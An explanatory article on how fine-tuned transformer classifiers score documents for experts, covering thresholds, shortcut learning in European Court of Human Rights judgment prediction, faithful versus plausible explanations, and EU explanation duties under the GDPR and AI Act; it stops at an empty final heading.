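# Explaining Transformer Text Classifiers to the Experts Who Use Them

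## What does a transformer classifier hand to the expert who must decide?

Text classification means assigning a document one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit, or sound or unsound as a clinical trial. Since Google released BERT in 2018, much of this work has used transformer encoders, neural networks that read a whole text at once and turn it into numbers. A developer takes an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on documents that people have labelled. The finished classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1 for any new document.

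In hospitals, law firms and evidence services, a person usually decides how to act on that score. Decision support means using a model to inform a person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a different use, the automated decision gate, in which a program has a model pick one of a few options and acts on the answer without human involvement. A gate can work with just a score and a threshold, but a person responsible for the decision also needs reasons to accept or reject the score, and the classifier gives none.

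### From abstract to score

An evidence service wants to know whether this invented abstract reports a methodologically sound randomised trial: "We randomly assigned 212 adults with knee pain to supervised exercise or usual care. Assessors blind to group measured pain at 12 weeks. Exercise reduced pain more than usual care."

The example has a real counterpart at McMaster University in Canada, where a research unit sends vetted studies to clinicians. *Benchmarking domain-specific pretrained language models to identify the best model* (Zhou, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes 210 classifiers fine-tuned there on the titles and abstracts of 42,575 articles. McMaster's staff call a trial sound only if it allocated participants at random, at least ten people per group completed the main assessment, at least 80% of those randomised had their main outcome measured, at least one outcome matters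 clinically, and any subgroup analysis was planned in advance. The staff apply these rules to the full article, but the classifiers get only the title and abstract. The invented abstract doesn't mention dropouts, so nobody could check the 80% rule from it. At best, a classifier trained this way has learned which abstracts tend to belong to articles that pass.

The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split. It then adds a marker token, CLS (for "classification"), at the front. The McMaster classifiers accept at most 512 tokens and drop the rest. Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard-size BERT.

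Twelve layers of self-attention update these vectors. In each layer, every token *i* produces a query vector *q*, and every token *j* produces a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The layer multiplies *q* with each *k* to measure how well they match, then scales the results so that they are positive and sum to 1. It uses them as weights to average the *v* vectors, and updates the vector of token *i* with that average. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, and a small network processes their result. After the first layer, the vector for "blind" already contains some information from "assessors". After the last layer, the vector for CLS has drawn on the whole abstract and serves as its summary.

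A final layer multiplies the summary vector by one set of weights per label and adds up the products. This yields two unbounded numbers called logits, here 1.2 for "sound" and −0.4 for "not sound". The softmax function turns them into scores that sum to 1:

score for "sound" = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^−0.4) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.67) = 0.83

The score depends only on the gap between the logits, so 5.2 and 3.6 would also give 0.83. The same design extends to more labels. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) used it in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* to sort medical articles into five types of evidence. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that the trial is sound only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies, and softmax does not guarantee this.

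### A label or a place in the queue

With a threshold of 0.5, the knee-pain abstract gets the label "sound", but the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier at 0.063 to catch 99% of sound trials, and that of another at 0.983 to keep out 99% of unsound ones. An abstract scored 0.83 would pass at the lower threshold and fail at the higher, though this comparison is loose because the classifiers differ. The researchers also trained each configuration three times from different random starting points, and the threshold that gave the best accuracy varied by at least 0.239 on average between those runs. A reviewer who has learned how to interpret a score of 0.83 may therefore have to relearn it after the next update.

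In *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how moving the threshold affects a related task, picking out randomised trials of any quality. At a threshold of 0.5, their combination of BERT models found 90.2% of the trials, and 95.3% of the citations it flagged were trials. After they tuned the threshold to find 99% of the trials, only 35.3% of the flagged citations were trials. For every 1,000 real trials, that works out to 98 missed and about 44 false alarms at 0.5, compared with 10 missed and about 1,800 false alarms at the tuned threshold.

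How much those misses matter depends on which citations people still read. In one workflow that Qin and colleagues tried, the model and one reviewer both screened every citation, and another reviewer settled disagreements. This found 99.8% of trials on average, compared with 91.9% for a single reviewer working alone, and saved about 45% of the labour of ordinary double screening. In a second workflow, people read only the citations that the model had flagged. This saved about 74% of the labour, but no one read the trials that the model scored too low.

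A service can also skip the threshold and sort documents by score. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, grows by roughly 5,000 articles a day, according to *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*. An editor with time for a hundred of them reads the top hundred. With the same score, the knee-pain abstract might be read on a quiet day but not on a busy one, even though nobody decided to reject it.

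The cost of an error depends on the expert's job.

| Expert | Work the classifier supports | Cost of accepting a wrong output | Cost of a missed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and evidence reviewers | Screening studies | A flawed trial shapes treatment advice | A trial that would change the advice stays out |
| Lawyers | Finding files to disclose to the other side | A confidential document goes to an opponent | Evidence stays undisclosed and the court may impose a penalty |
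| Content moderators | Reviewing flagged posts | A harmless post comes down | A threat stays online |
| Clinical coders | Assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes | A patient's record shows an illness the patient never had | The hospital loses payment for care it gave |
| Journalists | Sifting leaked files or public claims | A story rests on a misread document | The story never appears |

An expert can in principle catch a document that the classifier wrongly selected, because it is on the screen, but usually does not see the documents that the classifier missed. An explanation of a miss therefore helps only if somebody opens the document.

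### Why small encoders are still in use

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, can also label a document and write out a reason if asked. These models had become so capable by late 2026 that readers may reasonably wonder why anyone still fine-tunes an encoder.

Much of what a fine-tuned encoder offers is lower cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets. At January 2026 prices, a million classifications cost about $5 to $33 with the encoders and $192 to $2,702 with the LLMs. The encoders were also generally faster, although GPT-4o was faster than two of the three on long film reviews. In accuracy, the best encoder led by about three points on news topics and trailed by less than two on film reviews. Both LLMs have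 since had stronger successors, so these accuracy figures are dated.

The institutional reasons for using an encoder have held up better. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines, so patient notes and client files stay inside the organization. It can also keep a fixed version and reproduce last year's scores, whereas a provider may update a hosted LLM at any time. Valdes Gonzalez also points out that encoders expose their logits, while many hosted LLMs do not. The hardware can be modest. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type*, Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues (2026) sorted trial abstracts with classifiers small enough for consumer-grade computers.

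The most recent evidence on accuracy is mixed. In October 2026, Rafe and Das found that a fine-tuned encoder with under half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was the most accurate option on most tasks that had their own labelled examples. The encoder sorted banking queries into 77 types with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for Gemma-4-31B, a far larger LLM with no training on the task. On a set of 150 other request types, the two models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable.

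*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) is less favourable to encoders. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the methods of published papers with Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option and needs no training. A prompt alone matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. With 500 labelled training examples per task, fine-tuned encoders closed a median 59% of the gap between the prompt and the published method, and a fine-tuned open LLM with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. An institution with few labels and the hardware for an LLM more than fifty times larger than an encoder should probably not choose the encoder for its accuracy.

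When labels are plentiful, a much simpler classifier can be about as accurate as an encoder. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared an encoder with a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences. The encoder was 21.1 points more accurate when both trained on 5% of the data, but only 0.9 points more accurate, within the margin of error, when both trained on all of it.

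Developers still build encoders. Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues (2026), in *Polish ModernBERT*, released encoders that can process about 8,000 tokens and tested them on legal topics, among other things. Some systems use both encoders and LLMs. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) describes an encoder that screens abstracts for population, intervention and study design, alongside LLMs that apply criteria written by experts.

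### Why the score comes without reasons

The word-counting classifier is a useful contrast because people can read it. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) describes the usual method, which gives every word in the vocabulary its own position, counts how often each occurs in the document, and learns a weight for each. If "randomly" has a weight of +0.9 and "pilot" −1.1, a reviewer can see how each word changed the total. However, such a classifier ignores word order, except where its builder adds short word sequences to the vocabulary.

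An encoder has no such list. Its last step is still a weighted sum, but of 768 unnamed numbers, each of which depends on every token through twelve layers. "Blind" can push the score one way in "assessors blind to group" and the other way in "adults blind from birth". This sensitivity to context is a large part of what makes encoders good, but it also means that no word has a fixed contribution to look up.

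The classifier is opaque even to its owner, who can print all of its roughly 110 million parameters and replay every multiplication without learning anything about randomisation or dropouts. Displaying the raw self-attention weights does not help much either. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of the field, concluded that clinicians cannot readily interpret them without further processing. Qin and colleagues report that this opacity is one reason review teams hesitate to use screening models, since key evidence might be lost without anyone being able to say why.

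From here on, an explanation means anything shown with a score to indicate why the model gave it. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes for an already complex model, from intrinsic ones, which come with a model whose workings are open to inspection. For text, the common post-hoc form is an attribution, a number for each token showing how much it raised or lowered the score. A classifier built to be explainable might instead select a passage first and compute the label from that passage alone. Because a post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the score, it can misrepresent how the model produced that score.

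This is why the field distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation correctly identifies what the model's output depended on. A plausible one looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a tool highlights "randomly assigned" and "blind" in the knee-pain abstract, but the score came mostly from "usual care", a phrase that happened to be common in the sound trials of the training data. The highlighting would be plausible to any trial specialist but unfaithful, and it would reassure the reviewer with a reason that had little effect on the score. Highlighting "usual care" would be faithful, and because it would look odd, it would alert the reviewer to a possible problem with the score.

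An expert can tell by looking whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) computed explanations for a McMaster classifier in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. They note that they had to measure faithfulness by proxy because no known method establishes the true explanation. Two well-established attribution methods agreed only moderately about which tokens mattered, with a correlation of 0.37.

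### Reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong. People who are sceptical of the model in general often make the opposite mistake of rejecting output that is right.

The most accurate McMaster classifier in the 2025 benchmark was right 88.2% of the time on the data used to select it. At that accuracy, a reviewer who accepts 1,000 of its labels without thinking makes 118 errors, all from over-reliance. A warier reviewer who overrules 118 labels, but picks them no better than chance, would correct about 14 errors and add about 104, raising the total to about 208. An explanation improves decisions only if it helps the reviewer tell which labels to overrule.

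Over-reliance can be measured only by counting how often experts accept a wrong label. In the study by Carvallo and colleagues, five medical experts labelled 200 articles each and rated what they saw on a five-point scale. The model's probability averaged above 4, and the highlighted words reached about 3 at best. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, so they don't measure over-reliance.

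## What can a score hide from the reviewer?

Some of the wrong labels a reviewer needs to catch come from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on the real question, like "usual care" in the knee-pain example. A well-studied example comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Researchers have tried to predict its rulings from text for a decade. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that accuracy was 79% in 2016, on 584 cases, and up to 82% in 2019, on 11,000 cases. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines what a model trained on those 11,000 cases relied on for its predictions.

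### One low score

Their classifier reads the facts section of a judgment, which court staff write. LegalBERT, a BERT model trained on legal documents, encodes the text in pieces of up to 512 tokens, and the classifier combines the pieces into one score for "violation". This label means that the court found a breach of at least one article. The classifier's macro-F1 on unseen cases was 81.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the model finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels.

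Suppose a lawyer at a charity uses this classifier to help choose which complaints to support. One client spent months in an overcrowded cell, and his case scores 0.15 for "violation". The charity's file opens with his name, his nationality and a note that a lawyer practising in the capital represented him. The charity's lawyer thinks the facts are strong and can't tell from the score why it is so low. The cause might be a gap in the prison records or the word "represented" in the file's opening.

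In the training data, that word was associated with "non-violation" because of how the case documents were laid out. About 2,600 of the 7,100 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the complaint on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether the state had breached anyone's rights. The dataset still labelled them "non-violation". In admissible cases, the applicant's background and legal representation appear in a separate procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. In inadmissible cases, the same details open the facts section, nearly always in one formulaic sentence. Paragraph numbers also differed, because the facts of an admissible case continue the numbering from the procedure section.

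| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |

The last row implies that answering "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" appears, and "violation" otherwise, would be right for about three-quarters of the training cases. Text length was a clue because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible complaint. The respondent state (the country accused) was another because some governments face certain complaints more often than others.

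A model may not use the clues in its data, so the researchers changed the text and watched the output. When they inserted "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, trained models switched to "non-violation", although the researchers don't report how often this happened. Deleting the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered the classifier's macro-F1 from 81.2 to 51.2, close to what random guessing would achieve.

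### Taking the shortcuts out

The researchers first deleted the paragraph numbers from the training data as well and trained a new model. To find misleading words, they used decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions, in this case about whether a word appears in the text. They limited each tree to three questions in a row, so it picked out only the most predictive words. They then removed those words, trained new trees on the rest, and repeated this to build a list.

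A specialist in the court's case law then marked the legally irrelevant words on the list. Her test was whether a word, taken alone, could enter into legal reasoning. For the violation task she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". For a related task she also rejected "religious", because she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word in "religious freedom". Another specialist might disagree about the last word she rejected.

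Country and length are properties of a whole text, so nobody can simply delete them. The researchers used adversarial training instead. The encoder *F* turns a text *x* into a summary vector *F(x)*, from which a classifier *C* predicts the outcome *y*. For each unwanted attribute *k* (the state, the length or the marked words), another network *D_k* tries to recover the attribute's value *y_k* from the same vector. Each *D_k* learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and *C* learn to minimise

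L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ λ_k · L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

where *L* is the prediction error and λ_k sets the weight on attribute *k*. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the *D_k* networks do worse. If training works, the vector still supports a prediction of the outcome but contains little trace of the country, the length or the marked words.

To see whether the model now relied on better parts of the text, the specialist marked the paragraphs that pointed towards a violation in 25 test cases. The researchers computed attributions with integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to changes in the input, and summed them to score each paragraph. If the specialist had marked six paragraphs, the researchers counted how many of them were among the model's six highest-scoring paragraphs.

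| Model | Overlap with the specialist's paragraphs | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 28.2% | – |
| Original model | 29.7% | 81.2 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5% | 82.7 |
| Country, length and marked words also countered | 34.5% | 81.5 |

The original model's top paragraphs matched the specialist's barely better than random ones did. The full remedy raised the overlap by about five points without lowering the macro-F1. On three related tasks, with another expert's annotations, the gain was about four to six points. The overlap rose on every task, but the samples are small, and the specialist had not chosen roughly two-thirds of the repaired model's top paragraphs. The comparison also assumes that the attributions are faithful.

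Later work found more errors in the labels. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were genuine. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the court had found a violation but used wording that the automatic labelling missed. They built a new dataset with 1,573 genuine non-violations and an equal number of violations, and LegalBERT trained on it reached an F1 of 77. This score is only roughly comparable with the 81.2 because the cases differ, but it comes much closer to measuring what a lawyer would want to know.

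Removing the inadmissible cases still did not produce good reasons. Namazov and colleagues used two methods to extract rationales, the passages offered as reasons for a label, from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A legal expert then read only those passages. In nine of the ten cases with one method, and seven with the other, the expert judged that the passages neither supported the finding of a violation nor contained enough information to infer it. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The model may have relied on poor evidence, or the extraction may have broken up good evidence, and we can't tell which from the expert's verdict.

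### What the lawyer cannot do with 0.15

The charity's lawyer could check the score by reading the whole file, but she can't see which passage lowered it. She has dozens of files to review and would like to go straight to the decisive paragraph. An explanation could direct her to one, but judging by the overlap figures, with this classifier it would often be a paragraph that a specialist would ignore.

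She also cannot notice the shortcut from the score alone, because 0.15 looks the same whether it comes from a weak complaint or from the word "represented". If a faithful explanation highlighted that word, she would have good reason to discount the score, because having a lawyer does not make a complaint weaker.

The reviewer also can't tell from the score that the file is unlike the training data. The classifier would give a score for "violation" to any text, even a shopping list, and the charity's file is a less extreme case of the same problem. The classifier learned from facts sections that court staff completed only after the judges had decided, whereas the charity needs a prediction before any judgment exists. The charity's files begin at paragraph 1 and introduce the applicant and his lawyer, which makes them resemble the inadmissible cases in the training data. The classifier might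 therefore give low scores to most of the charity's clients. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) notes that only a small minority of papers on predicting judgments actually forecast outcomes, and that the models in those papers are much less accurate.

If the charity turns the client down, he will want to know why, and so may a colleague who has to defend the decision. "The model gave it 0.15" is not a reason either of them can examine or dispute, and in some settings the law requires more. The lawyer can read the file and write her own reasons, but those would justify her decision without showing why the classifier scored the case so low.

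### Predictive words and words the model uses

The court dataset had an unusual labelling fault, so it may not show whether shortcuts matter elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using summaries of decisions that judges had already written. The best simple classifier in the study used 5,000 three-word phrases. An LLM picked out 200 that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier using only those 200 reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, against 62.3 with all 5,000. Doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 51 from the same summaries.

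The full classifier depended little on the 200 phrases, however. Its macro-F1 fell only to 60.9 when the researchers deleted them from the test cases, and retraining without them gave 61.6. The list is also unreliable. A law professor agreed with the LLM about just 53% of a sample of phrases, and one of the supposed giveaways, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a type of claim, and everyone would know the type of claim before the hearing.

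*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether models use the patterns that predict a label. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests kept ten that were associated with particular labels. Another LLM then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measured whether the model's score for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a model of similar design, depended on six. The pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second was strongly associated with a label, but neither model used it.

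Suspicious words from the training data therefore still need to be tested on the model, and the results may not hold for its replacement. The method finds only patterns that a short computer program can check for, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### The case for relying on accuracy

Some critics think it is a mistake to demand explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can justify using a medical model that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed it was false. London says that if a hospital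 chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, patients are harmed by the extra errors.

London wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks for which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He says developers should test the model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep checking it as clinical practice changes.

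London also answers a popular counterexample, in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. Critics took this as proof that doctors need models they can read. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the error would be using it to decide who needs care. The court classifier is a fairly good example of the same problem. It was good at predicting the labels in its dataset, but it was a mistake to treat those labels as a record of whether states had violated the Convention.

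Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that their supporters expect when a clinician is deciding about an individual patient. They favour thorough validation instead, but still see a role for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

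The court study is better evidence for that kind of audit than for explaining single cases to reviewers. Researchers and a specialist found the shortcuts by studying the whole dataset, using word lists, counts and attributions for many cases. They did not test whether a lawyer looking at one highlighted file would have noticed anything wrong.

### What validation catches and what it misses

Validation measures a model's accuracy on labelled documents that it did not train on. It can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, or that it does worse than the staff it is meant to help. But the court classifier would have passed the usual form of validation, because the test set had the same fault as the training set. Namazov and colleagues found that only 382 of the 1,024 test cases labelled "non-violation" were genuine. The shortcut therefore helped the classifier on the test set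 too.

More demanding tests, such as deleting the paragraph numbers, did find problems. T.Y.S.S and colleagues devised another for a related task, in which the model is given the articles the applicant says the state breached and must predict which breaches the court found. Applicants invoked Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of the training cases, and the court found a violation in 85% of those. A model can do well on such an article by nearly always predicting a violation. The researchers therefore also calculated a stricter macro-F1, which for each article used only the cases where the applicant had alleged a breach. The original model scored 59.0 on this measure, compared with 68.2 on the standard macro-F1.

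Someone must suspect a problem before designing a test for it. The varied datasets London calls for would help, since a collection without paragraph numbers would have exposed the model's dependence on them even if nobody had suspected it. But a new collection from the same court, in the same format, would not have exposed it. Explanations can suggest what to test, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Care is still needed if an LLM replaces the encoder, because *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that LLMs memorise the court's well-known cases, which can make them look better at prediction than they are.

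An average can also hide a shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts and trained simple classifiers on top of an encoder they left unchanged. In one experiment, they added words to book reviews so that the words usually matched the label "helpful" or "unhelpful". Accuracy was 81% on new reviews with the same pattern and 12% on reviews with the pattern reversed. Patterns in real documents would rarely change so completely.

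Another of their experiments is more worrying because the overall result looked normal. They added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. Accuracy was 76% on familiar data and 74% on a mixed test set. But it was 87% when the actor's name matched the review's true label and 57% when it did not, so the 74% figure could mislead someone checking a review that mentions Sandler.

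London's argument is mainly about whether an institution should use a model at all, and it is strong on that question. But once the institution has decided to use one, the reviewer still has to work out which of its labels to overrule. A doctor prescribing aspirin often can't tell in advance which patients it will help, so the average effect is the best available guide. A reviewer, however, can read the document, and showing her the passage behind the score gives her something to check.

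Accuracy figures can't show whether reviewers make good use of such pointers, so this has to be tested. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats a model's accuracy, the faithfulness of its explanations, users' understanding and the benefit to patients as separate properties that each need their own evidence. It recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same.

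## When does the law require more than a score?

An evidence service probably has no legal duty to explain why the knee-pain abstract scored 0.83, because the score is about a document and EU law mostly imposes duties when a score affects a person. The charity's client, whose complaint scored 0.15, may be owed an explanation, as may anyone whose application for a loan, a job or a benefit passes through a classifier.

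In an invented example, a city benefits office receives more disability claims than its caseworkers can read promptly. It buys a text classifier, fine-tuned on past files, that scores each new claim for "eligible", and the caseworkers read the highest-scoring claims first. One claimant writes, "Since the accident I can stand for ten minutes at most. My sister does my shopping. On good days I help at the library." Her claim scores 0.22, and a caseworker refuses it some weeks later.

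### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The office would say that its caseworkers decide, and if so, Article 22 doesn't apply to its decisions.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made much the same argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

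A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It found the effect significant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score counts as the decision.

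Under a narrower reading, the agency would not have owed OQ an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally don't know how the score was calculated.

Article 22 may therefore apply to the benefits office if its caseworkers refuse nearly every claim that scores below 0.3, even though they sign the decisions themselves. But the court named no percentage, and it was worried about a gap in protection when the agency and the lender are separate companies. An office that runs its own classifier could argue that this gap doesn't arise. It could also argue that a low score only delays the decision if caseworkers eventually read every file with care, though a long wait for money to live on may well be a significant effect.

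If Article 22 does apply, explaining the score is not enough to make its use lawful. The court called the article a prohibition in principle. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Disability files also contain health data, so the office would need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards. The claimant could still ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result.

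The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final law were still to come.

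### What the claimant can ask for

When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The GDPR mentions explaining a particular decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. They read the binding articles as requiring just a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights.

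In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

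The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data the company used.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK much more so that she could check the account. The list included the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, the ranges of data that earned the same value, and scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. For the benefits classifier, the nearest thing to a formula would be its parameters, from which the claimant would learn nothing. The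 CJEU also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, and suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" are especially important for classifiers because, in effect, they require a faithful explanation. A plausible explanation that misreports the model would not meet the duty. If the company's real assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, it had to explain how the real result arose. The judges did not say how to check an explanation's faithfulness for a neural network, and faithfulness could be hard to prove when attribution methods disagree, as they did about the McMaster classifier.

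Trade secrecy alone does not justify refusing an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case. The vendor of the benefits classifier might therefore keep some details from the claimant, but the authority or court decides which ones, not the vendor or the office.

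It's still unclear what a good explanation looks like in practice. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines to make explanations meaningful and useful for seeking redress.

### What the caseworker needs

Article 15 gives the caseworker no rights, because the decision is not about her. The EU's 2024 AI Act does cover people in her role. Its main duties here concern high-risk systems, including those used in the areas listed in its Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Judging eligibility for essential public benefits falls under access to essential services. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider because it develops the system, and the benefits office is the deployer because it uses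 the system.

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If the vendor knows that the classifier does badly on translated letters, it has to tell the office. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige anyone to build in explanations.

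Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. This duty is modest, because a vendor could put a warning on the screen and argue that it had complied, and the article doesn't require anyone to count how many wrong scores caseworkers accept.

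Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness of that bias. The criticism seems fair. A caseworker with four minutes per file will probably rely on the score whatever warning the provider displays, and her workload is set by her office, not the provider. Article 14 allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, but the provider must still foresee conditions in the office.

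Article 86 of the Act separately gives the claimant a right to obtain from the office "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can cover decisions that a human makes with a system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR often leaves out. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides this right.

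Article 86 leaves room to argue about how heavily a decision must depend on the system. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, while recital 171, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" that output. An office that refused a claim chiefly because of a medical report could cite the recital to argue that it owes no explanation. The claimant could answer that only the article is binding.

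People often confuse the duties to claimants with the duties to caseworkers, because "transparency" and "explainability" can refer to either.

| | The claimant | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22, AI Act Article 86 | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 |
| Who must act | The office, or an outside agency if its score is the decision | The vendor, with some measures left to the office |
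| What the person should get | A plain account of how the decision came about | The system's known limits, help with interpreting scores and the power to overrule them |
| Purpose | To contest a decision already made | To catch a wrong score before it becomes a decision |

### Dates of application

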